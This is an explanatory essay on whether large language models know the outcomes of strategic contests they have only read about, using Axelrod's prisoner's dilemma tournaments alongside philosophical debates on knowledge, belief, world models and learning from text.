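# Whether large language models know the outcomes of strategic contests they have only read about

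## What it would mean to know the outcome of a contest

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Current models usually answer correctly when asked who won the Battle of Waterloo, a famous chess match or a game-theory tournament, and they can describe what tends to happen when a negotiator bluffs and the other side refuses to concede. These are all contests in a broad sense, because the result for one party depends on what an opposing or self-interested party does. A model may have been trained only on text about such contests, without ever having had an opponent. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a model knows how contests turn out, partly because "know" has several meanings. A pair of computer tournaments from around 1980 helps to distinguish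 them.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, wanted to find out how to play the prisoner's dilemma well. In this game two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither knows what the other will do. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the points he used (the row player's come first):

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
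|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting scores more whatever the other player does, since it earns 5 points rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. But if both players defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 each they would have got by cooperating. The definition also requires the score for mutual cooperation to be higher than the average of 5 and 0, so that the players cannot do just as well by taking turns exploiting each other.

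When the same two players meet many times, each can base its choices on what the other did earlier, and how to play is no longer obvious. Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for this repeated game and received fourteen entries. Each played 200 moves against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, and Axelrod ranked them by total points. Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. It was the simplest entry and averaged 504 points a game, compared with the 600 that unbroken mutual cooperation would have earned. Axelrod then held a second tournament, in which the players did not know how long a game would last, and received sixty-two entries from six countries. All the entrants had Axelrod's report of the first result, but only Rapoport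 submitted Tit for Tat, and it won again.

Axelrod had proved that no strategy is best against every opponent, provided the players care enough about future moves, although many readers concluded that Tit for Tat was the best. The best reply to a program that always defects is always to defect, while the best reply to one that cooperates until you defect and then never cooperates again is never to defect. You therefore can't choose the right first move without knowing which of the two you are playing.

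So the result depended on who entered, and in the first tournament it depended heavily on a single entry, DOWNING, which finished tenth. DOWNING tried to estimate how responsive its opponent was, but it started from a pessimistic guess and defected on its first two moves. Tit for Tat's responses led DOWNING to cooperate, while those of most of the other strong programs did not. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the score table, in which Tit for Tat made 597 points against DOWNING and six of the other seven programs in the top eight made between 158 and 309. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol Rapoport, who entered Tit for Tat.) When Rapoport, Seale and Colman matched the top eight only against one another, Tit for Tat tied for last place.

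They also changed the format, splitting the fifteen programs into three groups of five in every possible way (756,756 in all) and sending each group's winner to a final. Tit for Tat won 11% of these competitions and the original runner-up won 30%. If you count games won instead of points, Tit for Tat comes last with none, because it never defects until the other player has and so can never finish a game ahead.

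The result of the second tournament has held up better, within limits. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times, because some of them make random choices. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original, won about 31%, so the original tournament might have had a different winner by chance. When they added 209 newer strategies, Borufsen's program ranked highest among the original entries, in 16th place.

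### Four things one might know

The first kind of knowledge is of a *past outcome*, such as that Tit for Tat won. Later findings about the game do not change that fact. The program Champion came second in the second tournament. Knight and colleagues found a bug in its code, and when they corrected it, Champion came twelfth. Champion still came second in 1980, but someone who concluded from this that it was the second-strongest entry would probably be wrong.

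A *general result* follows from the rules, whoever plays. In the single game, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. The argument extends to any repeated game whose length both players know. Neither player has a reason to cooperate on the last move, so nothing done on the second-to-last move can influence it, and so on back to the first move. Axelrod's first tournament used such a game, with an announced length of 200 moves, yet its top eight programs never defected first, or did so only in the last few moves. Anyone who used the general result to guess the past outcome would have guessed badly.

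*Conditional predictions* concern what would happen if a given move were made against a given opponent. One example is "this opponent will cooperate again if I answer its defection with one of my own". This is true of TESTER, an entry that opens with a defection to test whether the other player retaliates. If the other player ever defects, TESTER cooperates and plays tit for tat from then on. But JOSS, a version of Tit for Tat that makes an unprovoked defection 10% of the time, answers a retaliation with another defection. If the other player doesn't retaliate, JOSS cooperates on the next move nine times in ten. Tit for Tat does retaliate, so when it played JOSS, the two programs traded defections. After a second unprovoked defection on move 25, both defected for the rest of the game, and they scored 236 and 241. FRIEDMAN never defects first, but after one defection by the other player it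 never cooperates again.

DOWNING uses such predictions to choose its moves. It estimates *p*, the probability that the other player cooperates after DOWNING has cooperated, and *q*, the probability that the other player cooperates after DOWNING has defected. With Axelrod's points, a player who always cooperates can expect 3*p* per move, and one who always defects can expect 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*. Against Tit for Tat, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so cooperation yields 3 and defection yields 1. DOWNING started with both estimates at one half, which gave an expected 1.5 for cooperation and 3 for defection, so it defected. Axelrod found that the same method would have won the first tournament by a large margin if it had started with a more hopeful guess.

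The last of the four is *how to play well*, which is an ability.

A person can have any one of these without the others. A quiz contestant may remember that Tit for Tat won but not know what the program does. An economics student in 1970 could have proved that both players defect in the single game, before there was a tournament. Someone who has shared an office with a touchy colleague for ten years may predict how he will react to a reprisal and still lose her temper at the wrong moment. And a person may return favours and slights in the right measure out of habit, without thinking of a rule. Axelrod's framework does not require conscious choice, and he applies it to bacteria.

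Axelrod's entrants suggest that the gap between information and ability is wide. The invitation to his first tournament included a sample program that defected only after its opponent had defected twice in a row. Axelrod later worked out that this program would have won, but nobody had entered it. Before the second tournament, the entrants all received the same detailed and accurate analysis of the first, including this finding, but they drew opposite lessons from it. Some concluded that it pays to be forgiving, and others that if people are going to be forgiving, it pays to exploit them. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered the sample program's rule and came 24th because entries such as TESTER exploited it. Most of the exploiters also did poorly.

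The large tournament that Knight and colleagues ran provides an example of the reverse case. Researchers had produced eleven of its top fifteen strategies by automated training rather than designing them by hand. In this kind of training, an algorithm varies a strategy and keeps the versions that score well. The resulting programs play better than any that Axelrod received, but they cannot answer questions about the game.

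### What philosophers mean by knowledge

On the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief, a person knows something when it is true, she believes it, and she has good grounds for believing it. A reader who learns from Axelrod's book that Tit for Tat won meets all three conditions. With a language model, truth is easy to check, but people disagree about whether the model believes anything and what its grounds would be.

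In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), Edmund Gettier showed that the three conditions are not enough for knowledge. Suppose a careless journalist never saw the tournament results, guessed that Tit for Tat had won, and published the guess in a respectable magazine. A subscriber reads it and believes it. Her belief is true, and she has decent grounds for it, since the magazine is usually right. But she is right only by luck, and most people hesitate to say that she knows who won.

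Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, holds that a true belief is knowledge when it comes from a process that generally yields truths. The believer need not be able to cite any grounds, so the view appeals to people who want to credit machines with knowledge. Some philosophers have also written definitions of knowledge specifically for language models. Reliabilists have difficulty saying which process is meant. "Reading magazines", "reading this magazine" and "reading this journalist" may differ greatly in reliability, so whether the magazine subscriber knows the outcome depends on which description one picks. The same difficulty arises for a model that is accurate about famous tournaments but often wrong about obscure ones.

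Most of what anyone knows about past contests comes from testimony, meaning what others say or write, accepted without checking. Testimony is the only source for the first tournament, because Knight and colleagues report that the source code is lost and only the published account survives, *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980). Philosophers have long disagreed about what a reader needs in order to learn from such an account. David Hume thought she must have her own evidence that such witnesses tend to be right, while Thomas Reid thought she may trust them unless something counts against it. A careful reader can sometimes do more than trust an account, by working out what it omits. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980), the account of the second tournament, states that each pair of programs played five games with an average length of 151 moves,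 but it lists only four lengths, 63, 77, 151 and 308. Five games averaging 151 moves total 755, and the four listed games total 599, so the missing game had 156 moves. Knight and colleagues recovered the missing length this way, using only the text.

All of this concerns *knowing that*, the knowledge of facts one can state. Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), argued that *knowing how* to do something is different in kind. His main argument is that the alternative leads to a regress. If playing intelligently required first consulting a true proposition about how to play, that consultation would also have to be done intelligently, since one can pick an irrelevant proposition. It would therefore require a prior consultation, which would require another, and nobody would ever make a move. On Ryle's view, being able to recite why Tit for Tat succeeded is a different achievement from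 playing the repeated game well.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that using a piece of knowledge does not always take a separate act of consulting it, so the regress does not start. They also argue from grammar that "she knows how to play" looks like "she knows where to play" and "she knows when to play", which plainly report knowledge of facts. On their account, to know how to play well is to know, of some way of playing, that it is a way for oneself to play well. Some people have read the manual and still cannot do it, so Stanley and Williamson add that one must grasp the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly, in the form in which it guides action. The word "practical" may reintroduce Ryle's distinction. The two accounts are more similar than they look when applied to a language model that describes Tit for Tat perfectly and then plays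 badly. Ryle would say that the model lacks the skill, and Stanley and Williamson would say that it lacks the practical grasp. On both accounts, the model's description did not reveal that something was missing.

### How a language model comes by its information

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model receives very large amounts of text, mostly from the internet, cut into short pieces called tokens, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The training procedure gives the model a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.69 if *p* is 50% and about 0.01 if *p* is 99%. The procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty.

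Suppose that a training text reads "the winner of Axelrod's tournament was Tit for Tat". A model has a lower loss if it gives "Tit" a high probability after "was", so pretraining pushes the model towards predicting the past outcome wherever the text states it. Pretraining would equally push it towards a wrong winner if a page named one. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the trained model as an approximation to the probabilities of what follows what in language. It is not a stock of stored sentences, and how its weights encode particular facts is a separate research question.

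Next, in post-training, developers train the model on examples of instructions with good responses, then on human ratings of its answers. Many current models also get training in problem solving, where they learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Lin argues that because post-training changes the same weights that pretraining set, it is wrong to picture it, as people sometimes do, as a layer of manners over a core of knowledge. A finished model's answer to a question about a tournament depends on both stages.

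An answer can also come from outside the weights. Lin separates the weights from the context, the text available to the model during a conversation, and from external memory, such as a database or search engine connected to the model. If a chatbot looks up Axelrod on the web and reports the winner, this shows that it can use a search engine, but not whether the model had the fact in its weights.

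### Whether the model has only read about contests

The description "it has only read about contests" fits pretraining on text. It was reasonably accurate for the language models of 2020, because their training was nearly all pretraining. For a current model, it is a claim about that model's training history and needs to be checked.

Post-training is the main reason to doubt that a model has only read about a contest. Games produce scores, which are convenient to reward. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define agents as systems that act, observe the effects, and use this feedback to adapt how they act. They note that the code around a language model may adapt its behaviour in this way by reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. That does not show that any particular model has practised the prisoner's dilemma. But a model that had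 played thousands of games against opponents that retaliate would have learned more like the trained strategies in Knight and colleagues' tournament than like someone who has read Axelrod's book. If it then played well, that would be little evidence of what can be learned from reading. Developers do not usually publish a full list of the tasks on which they train, so an outsider often cannot tell whether a model has practised a game.

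A model can also gain practice during a test. Its weights stay fixed while it plays a repeated game, but its context records the opponent's moves, and by the tenth move it has evidence about this opponent that it could not have got from reading beforehand. Its first move, or a prediction it makes before play begins, is therefore better evidence of what it had already learned. A model that can write and run code could also practice outside the game. Knight and colleagues ran their tournaments with free and open software, which the model could use to find out how TESTER responds to a reprisal, much as Axelrod ran the programs to find out who would win.

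The closest thing to a model that has only read about a contest is therefore a base model, which has had only pretraining, working without tools. Its training text would still need checking, because the code for the second tournament's entries has been on a University of Michigan website since the 1990s, and reading a program is not quite the same as reading about it. Base models are also hard to question because they haven't been trained to follow instructions. Given a question about Axelrod, one may continue with more questions in the same style.

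## The view that the model has only words about contests

On one view, a base model trained on everything ever published about Axelrod's tournaments could still have learned only how people write about them. Some who hold this view would deny that the model knows who won. Others would accept that it knows who won and deny only that it can tell how an opponent will respond to a move.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

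Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means, however much text it is given. They call the observable side of language its form, such as marks on a page, pixels or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent that someone could use *e* to communicate. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*. The intent concerns something outside language, which can be physical, such as a window the speaker wants open, or abstract, such as a bank account. Training text contains the expressions but not the intents, so they conclude that a model with only the text has too little to learn the relation from.

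They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph over an underwater cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments, O has no idea what coconuts or ropes are, but it remembers that B used to praise messages with similar wording, so it does the same, and A is satisfied. Then an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. O has nothing useful to send. A bear attack is a contest, since what happens to A depends on what the bear does, and A needs to predict how the bear would react if A used the sticks.

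Bender and Koller tested the bear example on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They wrote a prompt in which a character called Robinson asks a survivalist for help, and had the model generate the survivalist's reply five times. Four of the replies gave Robinson different advice: to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, to go back to civilization and get his gun, to hold the sticks over his head so that his heart would stop, and to strap the sticks to his chest and run. The other was an encouraging hashtag. They took this as a sign that GPT-2 did not know what the prompt meant.

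GPT-2 turned out to be a poor guide to what text prediction can achieve. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had collected foolish answers that it gave to questions other than the one about the bear. In *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong put the same questions to GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, which handled them all well. A current chatbot ought to give Robinson passable advice, if only because the web contains a lot about bears and sticks, while A and B had never discussed them.

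A model could answer well without refuting the argument, because the scenarios are "illustrative, not diagnostic", as Julian Michael (2020) notes in *To Dissect an Octopus*. Bender and Koller had already explained convincing replies by saying that A alone supplies their meaning. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call the tendency to find meaning in such replies "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. A defender of the argument can also point out that chatbots have had post-training. Bender and Koller exempt from it systems whose training data mark how one text bears on another, as reading-comprehension tests do, because such data go beyond form.

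These defences have a drawback, because Bender and Koller did make predictions. They wrote that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals", got no correct answer in five attempts, and suggested that the sum was beyond any pure language model. Within a year GPT-3, also a pure language model, could add two-digit numbers. Anyone who discounts later successes must also discount GPT-2's failures, which leaves the argument dependent on whether form contains too little to learn from.

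Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, defends that claim without relying on any test. Nissani imagines two communities whose worlds are so different that they share no concepts. Their languages happen to have the same words, one for each concept, and the same probability of each word in each context. A language model learns only the words and the probabilities, which fit both worlds equally well. So it cannot tell which world its words are about, and Nissani concludes that it doesn't understand them.

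Nissani supports the coincidence with the maxim that whatever exists is possible. But the existence of one language with these statistics doesn't show that a language about entirely different things could have them too. Suppose that the second community had a text identical to Axelrod's report, with the same payoffs, rules for each entry and scores. Whatever that text was about would have to behave very much like a prisoner's dilemma tournament. The model might be unable to tell what "cooperate" refers to, but this matters less for some questions than for others. If you replace "cooperate" and "defect" with nonsense words throughout the payoff table, the game still has exactly one equilibrium, so general results like this don't depend on what the words refer to. Past outcomes depend on it more, because the fact that Tit for Tat won concerns a particular program in a particular year.

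A better reply for past outcomes is that nobody needs direct contact with a thing to know about it. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, ask how the octopus O's access to the islands differs from human access to viruses or quarks. Physicists mostly see numbers and graphs on a screen and reason from there. Gomes and Shyam follow the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that anything one knows can be evidence for something further, however one came to know it. Tycho Brahe observed the planets, Kepler inferred from the observations that planets move in ellipses, and Newton inferred a law of force from Kepler's conclusions. The people who write training texts have dealt with the world, so their texts are far from random. If O overheard enough of their reports, it might know what was going on, much as a historian does.

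Newton, however, could already understand what Kepler wrote, and Bender and Koller deny that O ever understands the text it sees. They cite Stevan Harnad's point that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone. Text may be connected to the world through its writers even if O cannot trace the connection. Gomes and Shyam make a good case that a being that already understands reports can learn from them about things it has never met. They do less to show how it could come to understand reports in the first place, though they point to experiments on what models represent internally.

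### Predicting the next word and knowing the fact

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, sets aside the theory of meaning and examines what people are asking when they prompt a model. His example is the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was", which a model will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". He argues that because the bare model, without the chatbot built around it, only predicts tokens, people are really asking it which words are likely to come next, given how words are distributed in the vast public body of human writing.

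Given the words "The winner of Axelrod's first tournament was", you could say loosely that the model knows "Tit for Tat" is likely to follow. But that is a fact about words, and Shanahan calls it a category mistake to confuse it with the fact that Tit for Tat won the tournament. He argues that knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" can't be the same as knowing that twinkle twinkle little, because there is no such thing to know.

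A model also predicts words in the same way for fiction as for fact, continuing a sentence about Frodo Baggins with "the Shire" just as it continues the one about the Moon. A person who believes that Armstrong was first can look it up, ask someone, argue about it and change her mind. The bare model can do none of this, so Shanahan denies that it has beliefs. He accepts that it contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but considers "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda" a figure of speech. In his view, training on human ratings changes little. The model then predicts which likely words raters would also approve of, and a rater who has never heard of Axelrod may approve of any plausible winner.

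In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says that his earlier paper asked when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", and that the answer depends on the system. He rejects many people's reading of that paper as a claim that models cannot have beliefs because they are just next-word predictors. The word ordinarily applies to someone who, when asked whether a pot is full, can walk over, look in and answer. A simple chatbot can't do that, but he thinks the word needs fewer caveats as a system gains the ability to process images, retrieve web pages, run code or control a body.

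By this standard, how we should describe a model's view of the tournament depends partly on the tools it has. Suppose a chatbot calls Champion the second-strongest entry because Champion came second. If the chatbot can also run the restored programs, it might find and correct the bug in Champion's code, rerun the tournament and change its answer, which is fairly close to looking in the pot. The underlying model could be the same with or without these tools, and Shanahan would still say that the model itself only predicts tokens.

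Shanahan's more doubtful claim is that a bare model's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot be sensitive to whether its sentences are true. Predicting text well may require keeping track of what the text describes. Gomes and Shyam discuss an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "E3, D3, C4". The trained model chose legal moves 99.99% of the time, compared with 6.71% for an untrained one. It had also developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered this representation, the model's outputs changed accordingly. A representation of a situation and how it changes, which can be used to predict what follows an action, is often called a *world model*. The Othello model's representation can be right or wrong about the position, so its mechanism isn't indifferent to truth in the way Shanahan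 supposed.

He could accept this and still not use the word "belief", since the Othello model had no second board to check its own against. The result may also not extend to ordinary prose, because a news report of a negotiation leaves out most of what happened, whereas a complete list of moves determines the position.

Shanahan sees a weaker case against the model when it comes to general results. Logic doesn't depend on subject matter: if all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever those words mean. The argument that both players defect throughout a 200-move game works the same way, so a lack of contact with the world doesn't prevent a model from following it. Shanahan worries instead about trusting the model's reasoning, because a model that completes patterns may produce an argument that looks valid but isn't, and nothing in its training guarantees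 otherwise.

### Knowing what makes a difference

In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024) argue that it is wrong even to consider a model as a possible knower. They were replying to Yildirim and Paul, who had suggested that models might gain knowledge of the world from their success at predicting text. Goddu and colleagues point out that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't good at arithmetic. People make these tools and use them to find things out, so the knowledge belongs to the people. They put language models in the same class, as tools that perform their users' tasks and have none of their own.

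Goddu and colleagues also argue that no amount of prediction, from any number of observations, can produce the human idea of a cause. Suppose you see lights on a wall in the order green, yellow, red, green, yellow, red. You can predict that green comes next without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the sequence, or what would change it. You lack "difference-making" knowledge, which would let you intervene. Animals and people gain this knowledge by acting and noticing what follows. Goddu and colleagues cite developmental research suggesting that the human idea of a cause grows out of experience with one's own and other people's goal-directed actions.

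The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why this would matter. Someone who has watched Tit for Tat and a partner cooperate for a hundred moves can predict the next move perfectly, but she may not know that Tit for Tat would respond to a defection by defecting. A player needs to know that before deciding whether to defect.

DOWNING, an entry in Axelrod's tournament, clearly learned from its own actions, since it estimated how its opponent responded to them. But it was a tool with no interest in its score, and Goddu and colleagues would presumably say that it knew nothing for that reason. If so, their objection to language models doesn't depend on the models having learned from text, and it would apply equally to a model that had played a million games.

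The causal argument concerns text, or at least passive observation, and the best reply to it is that people learn about most causes from reports. Besides sequences of moves, the literature on the tournaments includes accounts of what happened when someone changed something. For example, when Rapoport, Seale and Colman removed the weaker programs, Tit for Tat fell into a tie for last place. Someone who reads this learns that the weaker programs affected Tit for Tat's ranking, although she removed nothing herself. Goddu and colleagues could answer that she understands the report only because she has made things happen in her own life. That may be true of human readers, but evidence about how children acquire the idea of a cause doesn't show that there is no other way to acquire it.

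Goddu and colleagues' claim that models don't act is harder to maintain for some current systems. In the agentic systems that van Duijn and colleagues describe, code called a "harness" connects the model to tools and returns the results, so the combination does act. But it works on tasks that people set, so Goddu and colleagues could still call it a tool.

Gomes and Shyam would drop the requirement of agency. They observe that people have used information from AI systems to make further progress in Go, chess and the study of proteins. They count as knowledge whatever supports a successful inference to new knowledge, so they conclude that the systems' information was already knowledge. But an abacus can support successful inferences too. Their argument shows that people can get knowledge from a machine, but not that the machine had it.

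### Graded by raters and graded by opponents

In *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models*, an essay that the newsletter Latent Space published in February, Ankit Maloo (2026) wants to explain why outsiders think that language models can already do a trial lawyer's job while trial lawyers don't. Maloo, who works on reinforcement learning for AI agents, suggests that outsiders see only that a brief reads like a legal brief, while lawyers see how the other side will attack it. He is less interested in whether a model knows facts, and he lists factual research among the tasks that suit language models.

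Maloo's main example is a Slack message. You are three weeks into a job and need the lead designer, Priya, who is overloaded, to review your mockups. ChatGPT drafts a polite request that she look at the files when she has a moment, with no rush. A friend in finance thinks it's perfect. A coworker with three years at the company tells you not to send it, because Priya will take "no rush" to mean that it can wait and can't tell whether the review will take ten minutes or two hours. The coworker suggests asking for fifteen minutes before Friday and naming the problem that is blocking you. Maloo says that the friend judged the text on its own, while the coworker simulated Priya.

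The example is invented, and it may support a different conclusion. The friend in finance is human and has dealt with busy people all their life, but makes the same mistake as the model. Unlike the friend, the coworker has worked with Priya for three years. A fairer comparison would give the model a description of how Priya sorts her messages and then ask it for a draft.

Maloo then contrasts chess with poker. In chess both players see the whole board, so a player can look for the best move by assuming that any opponent will play as well as possible. In poker each player can see cards that the others can't, so a bet gives opponents evidence about the bettor's hand, and each player has to consider what the others will infer. Maloo's standard of good play is Pluribus, a poker program that first calculates how it would act with every hand it could be holding, then balances its bets across those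 hands so that opponents learn little from them. He thinks that language models, by contrast, are consistently agreeable and tend to take statements at face value, and that a human negotiator can probe for these habits and exploit them.

But Pluribus and the coworker succeed in different ways. The coworker has a detailed understanding of one person, while the procedure that Maloo quotes for Pluribus protects it against opponents in general without needing to understand any of them. Being easy to read is a weakness in poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, but it can help in other contests. Tit for Tat was very predictable, and Axelrod gave its clarity as one reason for its success, since other players could recognise that cooperating with it benefited them. The coworker's message to Priya also improves on ChatGPT's by being easier to read. Maloo's warning applies best to contests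 in which the parties have little to gain from understanding each other.

Maloo's explanation of the models' weakness combines a claim about training with a claim about text, and either could be true without the other. The claim about training is that human raters judge a model's output on its own, so the model learns to write what sounds reasonable. A negotiator learns from how the other side responds, such as when someone exploits a concession that reveals weakness. Maloo says that models are "graded on artifacts, not on reactions". If this were the whole problem, a model might have all the relevant information and still write the accommodating email because raters had preferred such emails.

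This claim is about how developers train models now, and they can change that. Maloo recommends training models among self-interested agents that react and adapt, and scoring them on results. He admits that scoring is hard for something like a negotiation email, since nobody knows whether it was good until the negotiation closes. Games are much easier to score, so his claim may already be out of date for some of them. He also says that a model can't adapt to an opponent who is testing it, because it doesn't observe the testing. That seems too strong, since the opponent's messages are in the model's context as they arrive. How well the model uses them is an empirical question.

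On this view, the skill was never fully written down. An investor who publishes a thesis leaves out how much money is at stake, how she timed her purchases to avoid revealing her plans, and what she would do if she turned out to be wrong tomorrow. According to Maloo, expertise consists largely of such unwritten answers to "what would I do if they did this?" If he is right, changing how raters score emails won't help much, because the model can get these answers only from experience or from someone who supplies them.

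Maloo states this claim at several strengths. In places he says only that the skill is "not fully contained in the text" and that models could catch up by brute force, though inefficiently. Elsewhere he says the handicap is permanent and the underlying knowledge is missing from the training data. He writes that to hold up against an adversary, a model must notice that a situation is strategic, work out what each party wants, simulate how they will react, and choose a move that survives those reactions. He thinks good prompting can already get a model to do all of this except notice. This concession fits badly with the stronger version of his claim, because a model that can simulate reactions when told to must have learned a good deal about them somewhere, most obviously from text.

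Axelrod's tournaments are an unusually favourable case for learning from text, because every entry was a complete written answer to Maloo's question. TESTER's code specifies what it will do after any sequence of moves, so its author could not leave any of the strategy unwritten. A reader can use the code to work out how TESTER would respond to a reprisal it never met in the tournament. Priya has published no such code, and she might not be able to write it.

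## The view that the model knows them as a historian does

In 216 BC an army under Hannibal destroyed a larger Roman one at Cannae, in southern Italy. Historians know about the battle mainly from Polybius, who wrote decades later, and Livy, who wrote about two centuries later. The two accounts disagree about how many Romans died, but nobody doubts that Hannibal won. If learning from text alone ruled out knowledge, historians wouldn't know who won at Cannae either.

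This is the parity argument for crediting language models with knowledge. Spelled out, it goes:

1. Historians know who won at Cannae.
2. They learned it from texts.
3. So it is possible to know a past outcome from text alone.
4. A model stands to its training text as a historian stands to her sources, in every respect that matters for knowledge.
5. So a model that correctly names the winner knows who won.

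The steps about historians are hard to fault. The University of Edinburgh's *Should you believe what you hear?* (2024), a course handout, uses distant historical events as its example of things we couldn't find out for ourselves. Gelfert (2018) writes in *Testimony* that most philosophers agree that people get knowledge from what others tell them, and disagree only about how and when. But these steps show only that a lack of direct contact with the battle doesn't disqualify the model from knowing who won. They don't show that the model does know, since a copy of Livy also lacks direct contact with the battle and doesn't know who won.

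The argument therefore depends on the model being in the same position as the historian, which is doubtful for several reasons. The historian could already read when she opened Livy. She had grounds for trusting her sources, she believes what she concluded, and her colleagues can make her defend it. Anyone defending the argument must show, for each of these, that the model has something comparable or that knowledge doesn't require it.

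### Whether the model believes anything

In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with knowledge, beliefs and desires. They begin with ordinary descriptions of what it does. If you ask it for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers correctly. If it attributes *The Varieties of Reference* to John McDowell and you tell it that Gareth Evans wrote the book, it admits the mistake and corrects itself. They treat such descriptions as observations and think research on systems like ChatGPT should start from them instead of from a theory of mind or the details of the computation.

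Cappelen and Dever then add a series of links between mental features. If a system consistently answers many different questions about a subject correctly, it knows something about that subject, and whatever it knows, it also believes. So if a model can say who won Axelrod's first tournament, how Tit for Tat chooses its moves and why DOWNING finished tenth, it knows about the tournament and has beliefs about it. They consider these links reasonable inferences rather than truths by definition, like the inferences people make about one another without examining anyone's brain, and they accept that strong evidence could override them.

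People who hold this view also answer the objection that a model is just predicting text. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, they argue, but it is still worth a hundred dollars. In the same way, a model could be predicting text and still know things, so the objector has to show that nothing that works by predicting text can know anything.

The argument's weak point is the word "answers". A pocket calculator reliably gives correct results for a huge variety of sums, but few people would say it knows arithmetic. If the calculator doesn't really answer questions, we need a reason to think ChatGPT does. The natural reply is that ChatGPT understands the questions, which is what the sceptic denies. Cappelen and Dever would say we can see that it understands. But *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphic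 assumptions, and if so, these judgements are weaker evidence than the same judgements about people. The paper also agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophical views contain anthropomorphic assumptions, so a sceptic can't simply rely on a traditional definition of belief.

Interpretationism, a view associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, offers a test that doesn't depend on intuition. On this view, a system has beliefs if we can predict its behavior well by attributing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts sensibly on them. Dennett's best-known example is a chess computer. Its opponent can't follow the program's calculations but can expect it to take an undefended queen, because a player who wanted to win would do so. If we attributed to a language model the belief that Tit for Tat won, we would predict that it names Tit for Tat when asked in French,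 corrects a user who credits TESTER, and marks down an essay that names the wrong winner.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) apply this view to language models along with its main rival, representationalism, which holds that a belief is an internal representation with the right content and effects. They think that models have internal representations, but they are less sure that models have the dispositions to act that go with beliefs and desires. They think this depends largely on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but the overall evidence inconclusive. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes more firmly that many different accounts of belief imply that language agents, which combine a language model with a stored memory, can have beliefs.

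Stability is a problem because a model can play many characters. If you ask a chatbot to be a Roman patriot who insists that Rome won at Cannae, it will insist on it. A human actor who plays the patriot still believes that Hannibal won, and she will say so after the show. A base model has no usual character to return to, and its performance never ends in this way, since everything it produces continues some document. If its prompt looks like the start of a careless student essay, it will probably continue carelessly.

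Cappelen and Dever's account of how models form beliefs makes this problem worse. In what they call a toy model, ChatGPT believes something because it is inclined to say it, and the inclination need not reflect any earlier state. But what it is inclined to say depends on the prompt, so in one conversation it would believe that Hannibal won, and in the next that Rome did. They could restrict a chatbot's beliefs to what it says when someone asks it a plain question. This works for a chatbot, because post-training gives it a default character, but it is hard to apply to a base model.

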